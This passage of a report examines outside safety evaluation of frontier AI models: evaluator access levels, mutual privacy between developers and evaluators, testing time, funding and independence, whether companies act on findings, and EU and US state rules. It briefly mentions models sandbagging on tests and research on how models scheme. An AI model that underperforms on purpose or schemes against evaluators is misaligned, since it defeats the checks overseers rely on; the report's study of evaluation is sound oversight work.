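| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What they learn about it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send it prompts, read its reasoning, test versions without safeguards | Basic facts about training and the developer's tests, more detail on safeguards | At least 20 business days |
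| AL2 | Also train it on their own data and see the probabilities of its next words | Also how the developer ran its tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days |

Deeper access mainly improves elicitation. Suppose a model writes a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the model's word probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is, but only if they think to check for it. Access to the model's internal workings may also help reveal sandbagging. Neither kind of access helps an evaluator who tests for the wrong harm.

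Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers. They say that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted AL3's full access to internals on a closed commercial model. Developers worry that evaluators could leak trade secrets, or that someone could use detailed outputs to reconstruct parts of the model. On-site work and restricted connections reduce these risks but take staff time.

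Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a problem of mutual privacy, in which the developer and the evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may want to see the training data to check for contamination. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, but doing so can reveal the test.

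Most outside tests run through a connection that the developer operates, so the developer could record every question. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set and withheld their fully private set. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), one company offered to keep no record of evaluators' sessions on request, but said this was not always technically possible before a release. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators may be unable to verify such a promise.

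Bucknall and colleagues discuss three possible remedies. A neutral intermediary could see both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needs to know, but both sides would have to trust it. Cryptography might one day prove that the developer had not recorded the questions, although they knew of no work on this. Secure hardware could run the test without showing either side the other's secrets. In an early demonstration, it handled only simple benchmarks and still revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.

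One objection to keeping tests secret from developers is that it stops them from helping evaluators. After an early outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have made the testers more effective if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the developer could give evaluators more information about the model instead of asking to see the test. That seems right, since developers can help with elicitation on practice tasks.

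Evaluators also need time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues found that outside testers got only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which was long enough to find obvious faults but seldom long enough to design new tests or repeat failed ones. In 2026, only 16 weekdays passed between SecureBio's first access to GPT-6.2 Astra and the model's release. But over a longer period the developer may keep changing the model, so the version evaluators test may differ from the one it releases.

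### Who pays the evaluators

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the cost of computing and provides the equipment and workspace. Transluce's income therefore does not depend on the pilot, although a tight computing budget could still limit how much of a model's ability it can draw out. OpenAI also has to approve the staff Transluce sends.

The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions rule out fees that depend on the findings, but not fixed fees. An evaluator paid a fixed fee may still hope for another contract. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that this kind of dependence could make evaluators favour their clients. A central fund that all developers pay into, like the one in the Gujarat experiment, would reduce that dependence, especially if someone other than the developer assigned the evaluators.

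Goodfire's role in the OpenAI pilot is harder to reconcile with the Forum's condition on independence. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's findings will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. Such work can make models safer, but outsiders should give it less weight as an independent check. Apollo, by contrast, has done joint research with OpenAI on how models scheme, which gives Apollo useful knowledge but also makes it more likely to share OpenAI's blind spots.

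There are also few evaluators to choose from. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR, for instance, has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could affect both.

Readers often can't judge these ties. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports left out important context, such as the evaluators' conflicts of interest and level of access to the model. It proposes a standard summary that covers this context along with the evaluators' identity, methods and review process. This would take little effort and would help readers tell an independent test from one in which the developer made most of the decisions.

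### Whether companies act on outside findings

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for evidence that companies respond to what outsiders find. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classified 211 as potential safety hazards, of which 179 met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and credited to the finding.

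Companies may have acted on some of that 86% of findings, because a company can fix a fault without announcing it, or announce the fix without crediting the evaluator. OpenAI's fix to GPT-6.2 Astra after SecureBio's warning would count under the Belfer researchers' definition only if OpenAI itself published it and credited SecureBio.

The result shows that outsiders usually can't tell whether a finding made any difference. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest that developers publish a response to each assessment, saying which recommendations they will adopt and how. Serious unresolved concerns would go to the board and, as a last resort, to a government body.

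The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, gives outsiders a more limited role. In its technical report, developers' internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and third parties "complement and support" that work where appropriate. The Forum says outsiders can confirm a developer's claims and add independent methods and expertise. This division suits tests that need detailed knowledge of the model. But if the developer decides when outside testing is appropriate, it can skip the outside test most likely to delay a release.

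### What the law requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring outside tests. It is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.5 of its safety chapter commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own tests.

The Code makes two exceptions. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it has searched properly but failed to appoint qualified ones, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty. Because so few evaluators are available, the second exception could matter a good deal.

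The Code requires "appropriate" access and treats 20 business days as enough time for most tests. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum level of access, but acknowledge that others may read the Code differently. These terms give outsiders a better chance to build their own tests, but the Code's commitment is only that outsiders will conduct evaluations, and it doesn't require them to write the tasks. Article 92 of the AI Act goes further in one respect, by letting the European Commission evaluate models and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. The Commission could have those experts build a test that the developer had no part in designing.

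American state laws deal mainly with disclosure and compliance:

| Law | What large developers must do | Does it reach test construction? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, and disclose how far third parties took part in risk assessments | No, only disclosure |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | No, only disclosure and reporting |
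| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year | Only if the developer's framework commits it to outside tests |

California's law also protects whistleblowers, who could reveal that a company had dropped an inconvenient test. But a developer can comply by truthfully reporting that no outsiders took part. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

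Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the section of the law that requires a framework. The developer writes this framework, which must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. An audit could reveal that outsiders haven't built a test for every severe risk if the developer promised they would, but the auditor will have little to check if the developer promised only to consult outsiders "where appropriate". The developer also hires the auditor, which was one of the weaknesses of Gujarat's old system.

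The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. According to the AI Frontiers essay, the verifiers would audit developers' risk management and report to federal overseers. Reporting to the government would make bad results harder to hide, but an audit of risk management needn't include new tests. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

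The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had circulated a rival draft, which would not require evaluators to be licensed and would override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.
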